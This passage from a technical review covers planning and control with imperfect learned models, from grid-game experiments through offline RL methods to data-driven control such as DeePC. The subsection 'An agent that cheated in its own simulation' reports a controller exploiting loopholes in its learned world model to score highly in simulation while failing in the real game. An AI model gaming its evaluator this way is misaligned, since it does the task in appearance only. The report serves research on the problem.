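Wang, Fan and Huang also ran an experiment to separate the size of a model's errors from their location. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve variables describe the state, and six of them are relevant: two coordinates each for the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions, such as a colour with no effect and an object that wanders at random.

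The experiment included 55 models, of which 48 combined the true rules with chosen amounts of random noise on the relevant and irrelevant variables. The other seven were neural networks trained on recorded moves. With each noisy model, the planner simulated all 256 sequences of four moves, took the first move of the best sequence and planned again.

Total error is the average squared error over all twelve variables in ten-step predictions. *Decision-relevant prediction error* counts only the relevant variables, weighted by how strongly each affects the value of the state. Some of the noisy models show how far the two can diverge:

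| Noise on relevant variables | Noise on irrelevant variables | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| none | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| none | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.2 | none | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The model with a total error of 0.151 succeeded in 97% of episodes, while the one with a total error of 0.152 succeeded in 37%. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that a lower error always goes with more success.

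Small errors, even in the relevant variables, did not lower the success rate. It stayed at 97% with noise of 0.1 grid cells per step, because the planner rounds predicted positions to whole cells. As with the 17 °C limit, an error can change the action only if it moves the prediction across a boundary.

Part of the result follows from the set-up. The planner uses only the relevant variables, so noise on the others cannot affect its choice. It also scores predicted states with the exact optimal values, which an agent would have only after solving the task. Wang, Fan and Huang knew which variables were relevant because they had designed the game. When they estimated relevance from data, about 40% of the weight fell on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Among the noisy models, wrongly counting just the colour as relevant weakened the correlation from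 −0.98 to −0.45.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the colour shows which of two goals is correct, and the other goal is a hazard. Success fell from 97% to 82% when the model had noise on the colour. It stayed at 97% when the model had the same amount of noise on a distraction instead, even though that model's total error was slightly higher.

Neither measure predicted planning success for the seven neural networks. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so if anything, larger errors went with better planning, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. It was trained without irrelevant variables, and its simulated states drifted away from the training data.

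Another network, trained only on random moves, never reached the goal. Random moves seldom pick up the key, so the network didn't learn to predict that event, and it predicted that every plan through the door would fail. Yet its average error on the "carrying" variable was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network that planned competently. Decision-relevant error can therefore be low despite a failure that depends on one rare event, even when it is measured on the right variables.

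### Identification for control

Since about 1990, control engineers have worked on *identification for control*, which means choosing the experiments and the fitting criterion so that the remaining model error does little damage to the controller. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) explains that an exact model is best for every purpose, but the quality of an approximate model depends on what it is used for.

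His example is a system that obeys dy/dt = −y + u but is modeled as dy/dt = u, without the −y term. Under a constant input of 1, the real output levels off at 1 while the predicted output grows forever. But under strong feedback, u = −100y, the real output decays at a rate of 101 and the predicted output at 100. Under weak feedback, u = −0.1y, the rates are 1.1 and 0.1, so the model is good enough for designing a strong controller but not for designing a weak one.

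The designer therefore needs to know the controller to judge the model, and needs the model to compute the controller. Gevers (2001), in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design*, makes this precise for a design that aims at a prescribed closed-loop response. Let y be the actual output, ŷ the output that the design promised, G(θ) the model with parameters θ, and S a filter that represents the intended response. Then

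y − ŷ = S[y(θ) − G(θ)u(θ)].

The left side is the control error. The right side has the same form as an ordinary prediction error, but its recorded inputs and outputs also depend on θ, because the controller that produced them was derived from the model. Standard fitting treats the recorded data as fixed, so it cannot minimise this quantity.

The usual remedy is to iterate: run the current controller, refit the model to the new data, redesign the controller and repeat. This can work surprisingly well with a wrong model. In the small system x′ = 2x + bu + w, where a faulty data sheet gave b as 0.6 instead of 1, one round led from u = −1.5x to u = −2.33x. With plenty of data in each round, further rounds give −1.78x, −2.15x and −1.90x, closing in on the best policy, −2x, although b stays wrong throughout. For an assumed value b̂ and a current policy u = −kx, the next k is

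[2 − (1 − b̂)k]/b̂.

This leaves k = 2 unchanged for any b̂, but the rounds converge to it only if b̂ is above 0.5.

The iterations happen to converge to the best policy in this example, but Gevers reports an analysis showing that in general they do not reach the lowest cost that any model in the class could achieve. They may not even settle on a stable loop. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) later gave an iterative method with performance guarantees that hold when the model class excludes the real system.

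Industry adopted the iterative approach quickly anyway, partly because it let engineers use data from normal operation instead of switching off the controller for an experiment. In a flexible transmission described in *Adaptive Control*, the controller designed from closed-loop data rejected disturbances faster than the one designed from open-loop data.

*Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* applies the same idea to estimation error. Its algorithm first makes a rough estimate of the parameters. It then looks for experiments that reduce Tr(HF⁻¹), the sum of sensitivity divided by information, because this sum sets the expected gap. Finally, it refits the model to the new data. In one simulation, an extra force acted at four unknown locations, and only one of them was close to the target. The algorithm concentrated its experiments there and achieved a lower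 control cost than random inputs or a design that tried to estimate all four locations well. The paper's guarantee assumes that the model class contains the real system, so it doesn't cover misspecification.

### Choosing a model by what its policy earns

A designer can also ignore prediction error and pick the model whose policy works best on the real system. For the heat pump, the least-squares value b = 0.42 led to a setting that overshot the target of 1 °C. The value b = 0.5 has five times the squared error on the same records (0.16 compared with 0.032), but it leads to a setting of 2 kW, which warms the room by exactly 1 °C.

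Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time, computes the best policy for each adjusted model and keeps the changes that raise the policy's estimated return in the real environment. The estimate comes from stored data, so the algorithm doesn't have to run every candidate policy. It pieces together artificial episodes by repeatedly looking up the recorded step closest to the current state and the action the policy would take. The estimate therefore depends on how much data there is and how the designer defines "closest".

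In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, losing one point per step for at most 500 steps. The model class omitted a rock that slowed the car and assumed a neighbouring valley had the same dynamics. With a small rock, planning with the maximum-likelihood model scored −500 because the car never got out. Removing the neighbouring valley's data improved the score to about −182. Choosing the model by return gave −123 without removing any data, as good as planning with the true model.

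Joseph and colleagues then tried to balance a plate upright in a channel of flowing water, using 45 minutes of data from controllers that all balanced it poorly. Their model class was the standard cart-pole model, which has three parameters and does not include the water. The policy from the best-fitting model kept the plate up for less than a second on average, while the policy from the model chosen by return kept it up for the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

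Even with unlimited computation and sufficiently dense data, the method can only find the model in the class with the best policy, and all policies from the class may be poor. For the curved payoff u − u² from earlier, no sloping straight line leads to the best action, 0.5, because its maximum is always at one end of the range. In a simulated pole-balancing task with an unmodelled wind, the chosen model's policy earned about 387 after 20,000 episodes, compared with 447 for the true model's policy. A far larger, table-based model closed that gap, but only after about 50,000 episodes.

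*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) has the same goal, and trains the model by following the gradient of the return with respect to the model's parameters. In a small problem where returns could be computed exactly, this method outperformed maximum likelihood when the model class was too restricted.

### One decision or many

One objection is that a model tuned to one decision may be bad for the next. Suppose the occupants now want the room to warm by 1.6 °C. Using the model that was perfect for the original target (b = 0.5), the designer sets the heat pump to 3.2 kW and the room warms by 1.41 °C. Using the ordinary fit (b = 0.42), the designer sets it to 3.81 kW and the room warms by 1.56 °C, which is clearly closer to the new target. Likewise, noise on the colour in the grid game was harmless until the task changed.

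The objection is strongest for an agent that receives new goals without time to retrain, and weaker for a designer who keeps the data and can choose a new model whenever the objective changes. If the model class is wrong, ordinary fitting doesn't produce a neutral, all-purpose model either, because the fit depends on which situations are common in the data.

It is also debatable whether the result is still a model. Joseph and colleagues describe a dynamics model as "an indirect policy representation", and their selection rule makes this literally true. For the heat pump with a fixed target, choosing b is the same as choosing the power setting. Since b no longer estimates the warming per kilowatt, measuring a different value is no reason to change b. By the definitions used here, the selection works like a direct method that searches over policies and uses the model's equations to express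 them.

The equations are still useful because they specify an action for every position and speed of the plate with only three parameters, which is probably why 45 minutes of data were enough. But the fitted masses and length need not match the real ones, so an engineer who measures the parts cannot tell from a mismatch whether the policy is bad. The procedure can avoid some of the loss from misspecification, but it can also make the remaining error harder to find.

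A value-equivalent model is closer to an ordinary model. It predicts rewards and values, which can be checked against observed returns, and a planner can use it to evaluate untried action sequences. It only partly fits the definition of a world model, because it may predict nothing recognisable about the next state.

Work on identification for control eventually led some researchers to drop the model. Gevers describes how the iterative schemes gave way to methods that tune the controller's parameters directly through successive experiments on the real plant.

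## Planning with a model known to be wrong

A designer can use an explicit model without planning as if it were correct. The planner can average over several models, prepare for the worst of them, avoid unfamiliar situations or keep its simulations short, and the designer can keep correcting the model. Each of these methods helps with only some of the model's errors.

### An agent that cheated in its own simulation

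Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in a paper also titled *World Models*, recorded 10,000 games of a Doom level played with random moves. They fitted a world model to these games and trained a small controller entirely inside the model. The controller had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

In early runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The controller could find them easily because it had access to the model's internal state, which a player never sees.

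Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the *temperature*, which sets how random the model's predictions are:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters stopped firing altogether, so the controller was almost perfect in the model but did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survives for about 210 steps. More randomness made the loopholes unreliable, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The added noise did not correct the model, and only testing in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best of the five temperatures.

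### Averages, worst cases and penalties

Suppose an agent must choose between two machines. The first earns 1 per step until it breaks, and the second earns 0.6 per step and never breaks. The agent has two models of the first machine and considers them equally likely. In one it never breaks, and in the other it breaks with probability 2% per step. With γ = 0.99, the first machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), where p is its probability of breaking per step. That is 100 if it never breaks and 33.6 if p is 2%. The second machine is worth 60.

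| Planning rule | Value given to the first machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence, using the average breakdown probability of 1% | 50.3 | second |
| Bayesian average of the two returns | 66.8 | first |
| Worst case | 33.6 | second |
| Bayesian average minus half the standard deviation | 50.2 | second |

The first two rules use the same beliefs but choose differently. Certainty-equivalent design averages the models and then computes a return, while a Bayesian planner computes a return for each model and then averages the returns. The order matters because the uncertainty persists. If the machine is sound, it is sound at every step, and the long runs this allows raise the average return. The Bayesian planner is bolder here, although it was more careful in the small linear system with a random coefficient b, where it used a smaller input. The Bayesian planner also accounts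 for the value of information, so in the example with two valves it would pay 1 for the inspection.

Bayesian planning handles estimation error well. As data come in, the *posterior*, the probability distribution over models given the data, shifts towards the true model, provided that the prior gave that model some probability (the *grain of truth* assumption). If the prior gave it none, the posterior can concentrate on a false model. Suppose a robot's grip holds half of the time, but the agent considers only two success rates, 40% and 65%, and initially treats them as equally likely. After 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, the odds in favour of 40% are about 400 billion to one, so averaging over the two models is practically the same as using the 40% model alone. With plenty of data and a wrong model class, Bayesian planning thus turns into certainty-equivalent design.

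A worst-case planner picks the policy whose lowest return over a set of models is highest. If the set contains the real system, the policy's real return can't fall below this worst case. The set can include systems outside the class the designer fitted, so this method can cover misspecification, but only if the designer has some idea of how large the error is. If the first machine really breaks with a probability of 5% per step, it is worth 16.8, half the supposed worst case. A wider set would cover this possibility, but a very wide set makes the planner reject any option whose return is uncertain.

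The third approach subtracts a penalty c(π) from the predicted return of each policy. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the error in the prediction, and π̂ has the highest penalised return. Then for every other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − c(π̂) ≥ V̂(π) − c(π) ≥ V(π) − 2c(π).

The outer steps use the assumption about the penalty, and the middle one holds because the planner chose π̂. So π̂ is nearly as good as any policy that the model predicts well, which usually includes the policy that collected the data. The inequality gives almost no information about how π̂ compares with a much better policy far from the data, where c is large.

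This approach is common in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes three well-known versions. MOPO lowers the predicted reward where several models disagree, MOReL stops a simulation when the uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the value estimates of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty.

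### Errors that all the models share

The guarantee for penalties needs a bound on the model's error, and nobody has one for a neural network. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*. The designer trains several networks from different starting weights or on different resamples of the data, and takes their disagreement as a sign of error. For any single prediction,

average squared error of the members = (average prediction − truth)² + variance among the members.

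Disagreement measures only the last term. If all members are wrong in the same way, the first term can be large while the last is close to zero.

Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble can fail badly, as the straight line fitted to the payoff u − u² shows. Lines fitted to different resamples of the 10,000 records all predict about 0.627 at u = 1, where the true payoff is 0, and they differ by only about 0.007. Subtracting ten times that disagreement leaves 0.557, far more than the line predicts for any action in the records, so the planner still picks u = 1. Adding a parabola to the ensemble would help, since a parabola fitted to the same records predicts about 0 there. The members would then disagree at u = 1 because they would no longer all be straight lines.

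Ensemble members can also share a gap in their training data. Five networks trained on random moves in the grid game could easily all predict that no plan through the door works, because their data would rarely include the key being picked up. Disagreement is most useful where the data allow the members' predictions to differ, so it detects estimation error much better than misspecification.

### Short simulations from real states

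*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limits how far errors can build up. Its agent alternates between acting in the real environment and training its policy on simulated *rollouts*. Each rollout starts from a real state the agent has visited and lasts only k steps.

Their first theoretical result implied that it was best not to use the model at all. Let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since it collected the data, and ε_m the model's error on that data. Going from zero simulated steps to one reduces one part of their error bound by an amount proportional to ε_π, because the new policy controls one more step. But it increases another part by an amount proportional to ε_m + 2ε_π. The increase is always the larger of the two, so k = 0 is always best.

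The term 2ε_π comes from a pessimistic assumption about how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured this growth and found that it was slower for models trained on more data. If ε′ is the model's error under the new policy, the best number of simulated steps under the revised bound is at least one whenever ε′ is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best number is 11 if ε′ is 90% of ε_π and 69 if it is half.

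On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what soft actor-critic, a model-free method, achieved with 3 million. On a one-legged hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and with 500 steps the agent could not learn effectively. The model's predicted returns for the hopping policy closely tracked the real ones, and on the other tasks its predictions tended to be too low. The agent also kept collecting new data, so short rollouts may not fully explain these results.

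Short rollouts keep the agent from reaching states that don't exist, but they don't correct a wrong prediction at a real state. In the earlier example of a machine with two settings, the model wrongly predicts that setting B never breaks the machine. The agent learns this error from a single simulated step that starts with the machine running. Since the learned value of an action includes the value of the next state, the agent still values B at 100, as if it had simulated the whole future. Unlike the safe horizon, which shortens the objective itself, a short rollout leaves the effective horizon unchanged.

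Later papers differ on how long rollouts should be. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts their length to where the model appears reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* drops explicit caution, trains an agent on a posterior over world models and uses rollouts of several hundred steps. Without penalties, long rollouts were essential for keeping value estimates from becoming too high. A likely reason is that the agent has to guess the value of the state where a rollout ends, and with γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the weight of that guess to about 5% after 300 steps. The method was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven datasets.

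### Staying close to recorded behaviour

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) repeated, on a far larger scale, the experiment of training an agent inside a learned model of a game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the actual game during training. The final stage of training took place entirely inside the world model.

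The design includes several protections against the policy exploiting the model's errors. Every rollout starts from a recorded situation. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the human players. The model also learns the game's dynamics from a uniform sample of the recordings, because training it on a selection of successful play would make its predictions too optimistic.

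In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. Dreamer 4's own policy before the final stage, which imitated the players using the same world model, is a more informative baseline. Training inside the model consistently improved on that policy, most of all on the hardest items.

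A wrong model can still lead to a better policy than the behaviour in the data. Hafner and colleagues describe their model as "far from a full clone of the game". Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves. But a human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, so it responded properly to many deliberate actions.

### Correcting the model with the planner's own experience

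Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, added one remedy at a time to a planner for simulated driving. They trained a world model on 22 million steps from an expert driving program, weaker versions of that program and deliberately staged mistakes. Ten times a second, the planner compares 270 candidate manoeuvres over the next 1.6 seconds. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Each controller drove 76 routes three times.

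| Controller | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no planning | 0.647 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planning with the model | 0.620 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| + penalty for predicted collisions | 0.702 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| + updates from the planner's own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| + retraining with extra pedestrian data | 0.801 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

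Planning alone did not significantly change the score, even though the planner corrected its course every tenth of a second and always included the imitation policy's manoeuvre among its candidates. The best candidate's predicted score was therefore at least as high as the imitation policy's, but its actual score could be lower if the prediction was wrong.

The collision penalty and the updates both raised the score significantly. The last step significantly reduced infractions, but the change in the overall score was not significant. When Qu and colleagues updated only the predictions of how the scene would evolve, the score reached just 0.719, so the predictions of reward and collision risk needed correcting too. The correction was also local, since the updates brought no improvement in two towns where the planner had not driven during training.

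On recorded crashes, the study's risk predictor gave a collision a probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact. The final system still had 68 crashes of its own while moving. The predicted risk of its own plan passed 50% in the last 1.6 seconds in only about 1 in 20 of those with vehicles or pedestrians. The recorded crashes came from the training data, which makes the predictor look more accurate than it is. There is also a selection effect, because a planner avoids the crashes it foresees, so most of those it still has are ones it didn't foresee. Accuracy on recorded crashes is therefore a poor measure of the remaining danger.

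Some errors don't go away with more recordings of the same kind. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a risk predictor can learn from recordings that braking leads to collisions. To counter this error, Qu and colleagues drew on knowledge about driving and added a training term that discourages the predictor from rating a manoeuvre as riskier when it includes more braking.

### Correcting the model with preferences

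Where fresh data would be expensive or dangerous, people may still be able to tell that a simulation looks wrong. *RENEW* uses this to repair a world model. An annotator sees two simulated transitions and picks the more realistic one. If the model gives them log-likelihoods ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, it implies that the annotator will prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)),

and training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the answers. The question has to be about realism, not success. Someone who judges maze runs by how quickly they reach the goal may prefer the one that passes through a wall, which would reinforce the exploit.

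Bhamidipaty and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of models to choose where to ask questions. In mazes of 10 × 10 cells, 1,600 labels collected this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from random places. The method would ask few questions about an error that all the ensemble's members share. The labels came from a program that knew the true transitions, and the study measured prediction errors, not how well an agent performed with the repaired model. The method is promising for correcting a model that is already good, but learning one from scratch took about a million labels to match 1,000 observed transitions.

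### Model-based and model-free agents on the same task

If wrong models were the main obstacle, model-free agents should do better than model-based ones on the same data. The few direct comparisons are inconclusive.

Qu and colleagues trained four other methods offline on their full driving dataset, with the same inputs and test routes. The two model-based methods came first and last. DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside its model, scored 0.82. TD-MPC2, which plans with its model while driving, scored 0.43 and got stuck in 53% of its runs. The model-free methods IQL and TD3+BC scored 0.73 and 0.63. How an agent used its model evidently mattered more than whether it had one. *SAFER* scored 0.80, but this isn't directly comparable because it also had the expert's labels and a million steps of its own driving.

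Models can help a lot when there is very little data, but they don't always. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) gave every method ten episodes, at most 5,000 steps, to learn to swing up a pendulum. Scores were the share of the final episode spent in the goal region. SAC scored 0, as expected with so few steps, but so did PETS, which plans with an ensemble. The method of Janner and colleagues scored 0.23. The paper's own planner, whose objective also rewards information about the system, scored 0.75, but it scored 0 without that reward. On a second task, driving a car up a hill, the full planner scored 0.38, hardly better than the random baseline of 0.32.

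A model may also help when tasks change. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), agents faced a sequence of tasks, and the model-based ones generally had lower regret than several variants of SAC. This is probably because the dynamics are the same in every task, so the agent can reuse its model.

Published rankings of offline methods should be treated with some caution. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many supposedly offline methods relied on extensive, undocumented trials in the real environment to choose their settings. Under a protocol that counts such trials, they developed two new methods, one model-free and one model-based, and both clearly beat the established ones.

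### The price of caution

A planner restricted to actions where its model is reliable can miss better actions elsewhere. In the example with the payoff u − u², a planner limited to the recorded range, 0 to 0.4, picks 0.4 and earns 0.24 instead of nothing. But if the payoff were the straight line 0.027 + 0.6u, the same restriction would reduce its payoff from 0.627 to 0.267. With 50 records and noise of 0.1, the designer could not tell which case applies.

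The loss is largest when the data come from poor behaviour, because staying close to the data then means staying close to that behaviour. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with a simple choice between actions, where a Bayesian agent does well on low-quality data but a cautious agent fails.

Caution can also lead to inaction. After retraining with extra pedestrian data, the driving system hit fewer people, but it got stuck in 11.0% of its runs, up from 6.6%, and completed slightly less of each route. A penalty makes the planner less likely to overestimate the value of its choice but more likely to underestimate the best alternative, and either error can lead to a worse policy.

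Qu and colleagues propose broadening the data before the planner needs them, by letting other drivers fail in a simulator while an expert records what they should have done. Failure does little harm in a simulator, but a simulator is also a model, and a planner trained on its crashes inherits any errors in how it represents real crashes.

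## The implicit model in methods that skip identification

A designer who distrusts every available model class can skip identification and compute the policy directly from stored data, as in data-enabled predictive control and virtual reference feedback tuning. The designer never writes down equations for the system, but the controller still has to predict how the system would respond to untried inputs. In several of these methods, we can work out exactly which model produces those predictions.

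### Planning with recorded trajectories

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) cuts a long record of inputs and outputs into overlapping windows, say steps 1 to 25, steps 2 to 26 and so on. Each window becomes one column of a *Hankel matrix*, and every weighted sum of columns is a candidate trajectory. The first few steps of a candidate must match the latest measurements, which fixes the plan's starting state. The remaining steps are the plan, and the planner chooses the weights that minimize its predicted cost.

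The candidates include everything that a linear system can do only if the record is long and varied enough. In a simulation by Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky with a fifth-order system, five past steps and twenty planned ones, the record needs at least 59 samples.

Suppose x′ = 2x + u, and the record contains two steps. In the first, the state went from 1 to 2 with no input. In the second, it went from 2 to 3 with an input of −1. The task is to bring the state from 1 to 0. Weighting the two recorded steps by −3 and 2 gives a starting state of −3 + 4 = 1, a final state of −6 + 6 = 0 and an input of −2, which is correct. This calculation does not estimate the coefficients 2 and 1.

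### Trajectories made of noise

Now add a third recorded step, which starts at 3 with an input of 1. It should end at 7, but a small disturbance makes it end at 7.1. The planner can then choose these weights:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 101 | −20 | −20 | |
| State before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Input | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| State after | 2 | 3 | 7.1 | 0 |

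In the weighted sum, the state goes from 1 to 0 without any input, but on the real system it would double to 2. The disturbance makes this error possible because it makes the three columns independent, so some combination of them matches any trajectory the planner wants. Without it, the third step would equal five times the first minus the second. A smaller disturbance doesn't help. With 0.001 instead of 0.1, the weights become 10,001, −2,000 and −2,000, and the plan is the same.

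Zeng, Bako and Ozay (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity of Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Regulator by Semidefinite Programming*, proved that a well-known direct design fails in this way. The design solves the LQR problem by convex optimisation over weights on the recorded data, and it returns the optimal policy when the data are noise-free. But for systems with one state and one input, with any random noise and a record of at least three steps, the optimal weights combine the data into a starting state of 1, no input and a final state of 0. The resulting feedback gain is zero with probability one, however long the record is.

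In their example, which has the same coefficients as the system above, the optimal gain is 1.618. The design returned this gain from four noise-free steps but returned 0 from four noisy ones, which lets the state double at every step. The proof doesn't cover larger systems, but the gain was also zero in every simulation of 100 random five-state systems, each run 20 times with a noise variance of 0.00001.

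Certainty-equivalent design with a fitted model tolerates error much better, since its suboptimality gap shrinks with the square of the model error. Fitting averages out some of the noise in the data, so trusting a fitted model is different from trusting the raw data.

### The estimate inside the direct formula

The usual remedy is to restrict the weights or to penalise large ones. Krishnan and Pasqualetti show that one such restriction amounts to fitting a model. They consider N experiments of T steps each, all starting from rest. The inputs of each experiment form a column of a matrix U, and its outputs form a column of Y. For a linear system,

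Y = GU + V,

where G contains the true effect of every input on every output and V is the effect of the noise.

A vector of weights z produces the planned inputs u = Uz and the predicted outputs Yz. Many different weights produce the same inputs, and they differ by combinations of experiments whose inputs cancel out while their noise does not. To exclude those combinations, Krishnan and Pasqualetti allow only z = U⁺u, where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U. These are the smallest weights that produce u. The prediction is then

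Yz = (GU + V)U⁺u = (G + VU⁺)u,

because UU⁺u = u. So the controller plans as if the system's response were G + VU⁺, the true response plus an error from the noise. This matrix also equals YU⁺, which is what ordinary least squares would give if the designer regressed all the outputs on all the inputs. The direct formula is therefore certainty-equivalent design with a model that nobody wrote down.

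With the three recorded steps above, a planner restricted to the smallest weights for a given state and input chooses u = −1.94x. Least squares on the same steps gives x′ = 2.019x + 1.041u, and setting x′ to zero in this model gives the same input, u = −(2.019/1.041)x = −1.94x. Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis prove in general that, with the corresponding restriction, the direct LQR design that Zeng and colleagues studied has the same solutions as least-squares identification followed by certainty-equivalent design. The zero-gain result does not apply to this restricted version.

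### Why the direct method wins on large datasets

The error VU⁺ is zero on average, because the noise is independent of the inputs. By Krishnan and Pasqualetti's bound, its square shrinks like T²/N. Their indirect method fits a model that predicts each output from a short window of length L, and the random part of its error shrinks like

L²/(N(T − L + 1)).

For T = 20 and L = 6, the two expressions are 400/N and 2.4/N, which differ by a factor of about 170. One reason is that the implicit model has about T² parameters, one for the effect of each input on each output, while the indirect model has on the order of L. Another is that the indirect method can cut each experiment's T steps into T − L + 1 overlapping windows and learn from all of them.

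This is why the indirect method does better on small datasets, even when L is too short for the real system. If the lasting error from a short L adds B to the indirect method's gap, the direct method overtakes it at a number of experiments N roughly proportional to T²/B, where T is the plan length. Halving B doubles the number of experiments needed, and so does lengthening the plan by about 40%. In the simulations, the direct method did get much worse with longer plans, while the indirect method was unaffected. Choosing a generous L does not always help, since the indirect model then fitted noise and the direct method did better.

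The direct method gains from the flexibility of its implicit model, which allows any linear relation between inputs and outputs, even an absurd one in which a later input affects an earlier output. A designer who explicitly fitted all T² numbers by least squares would get the same policy from the same data, so none of this shows that having no model helps.

### Direct control as identification with fewer assumptions

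Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky reach a similar conclusion, starting instead from an indirect method that fits a predictor of several future outputs by least squares. The method requires that later inputs not affect earlier outputs and that the system's order equal a chosen number. They drop both requirements and turn the least-squares fit into a penalty on the weights, which gives a regularised form of DeePC. This form is a *relaxation* of the indirect problem, meaning it allows every solution the indirect problem allows and possibly more.

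The penalty thus serves the purpose of identification. In simulations with a very small penalty, the predicted cost was far too low and the real performance was very poor. With a large enough penalty of the right form, the predictions follow the least-squares fit. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky consider it debatable whether the data matrix itself is a model, and they use the word only for equations with parameters.

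They tested the direct and indirect methods on two problems, one with noisy data and one with a wrong model class. In the first, the system was linear and the designer knew its order. Both methods did well up to a noise level of about 2%, but beyond that the direct method got worse while the indirect one hardly changed. In the second, the data were noise-free and came from a predator-prey model whose nonlinearity they could increase gradually. The indirect method, which fitted a linear model of order four, got worse as the nonlinearity grew, while the direct method performed about the same.

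The second result is more surprising, because DeePC also uses linear combinations. They hypothesize that a sufficiently complex linear system can approximate a nonlinear one well, and DeePC puts no limit on complexity. Their tests covered only single plans, carried out without corrections along the way. The researchers also chose both methods' settings for good real performance, which a designer could do only by trying them out. In the car simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, more data did not remove DeePC's error on bumpy ground, so this flexibility isn't always enough.

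### Virtual reference feedback tuning

The second stored-data method produces a fixed policy instead of a new plan at every step. The designer specifies how the finished loop should respond to a reference signal r, such as the setting on a thermostat. For the system x′ = 2x + u, the target might be x′ = 0.5x + 0.5r, which makes x settle at r when r is constant.

For each recorded step, the designer works out which reference would have led to the recorded next state if the loop had already behaved as intended. Here that is r = 2x′ − x. The first two recorded steps give references of 3 and 4. They are called virtual because nobody applied them. A policy of the form u = k₁x + k₂r should then reproduce the recorded inputs:

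k₁ + 3k₂ = 0 and 2k₁ + 4k₂ = −1.

The solution is k₁ = −1.5 and k₂ = 0.5, and substituting it into the real system gives exactly the target. The designer uses least squares when there are more steps than unknowns.

In this example, noise gives the direct method an error that more data does not remove. The virtual reference depends on the next state, so it contains the noise, and least squares underestimates the effect of a noisy variable. Suppose the designer uses many short experiments with random inputs, and the noise has half the standard deviation of the inputs. As the data accumulate, the estimates approach k₁ = −1.2 and k₂ = 0.4. The loop then follows x′ = 0.8x + 0.4r, and at a constant reference it settles around twice the desired value. If the noise is as large as the inputs, the loop is unstable. An ordinary fit of x′ = ax + bu to the same data would converge to a = 2 and b = 1 and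 lead to the correct policy.

Campestrini, Eckhard and colleagues note in *Model Reference Control Design by Prediction Error Identification* (2012) that a different estimator, based on instrumental variables, can remove this bias but uses the data less efficiently. They propose rewriting the system model in terms of the policy. In the example, the right gains are k₁ = (0.5 − a)/b and k₂ = 0.5/b, so every pair of gains corresponds to one pair of coefficients a and b. The designer can therefore search for the gains whose corresponding model best predicts the recorded outputs. This method is direct in that it estimates only the policy, but it is also ordinary identification with the model written in terms of the gains. For designs with a prescribed response, they call the opposition between the two routes "essentially meaningless".

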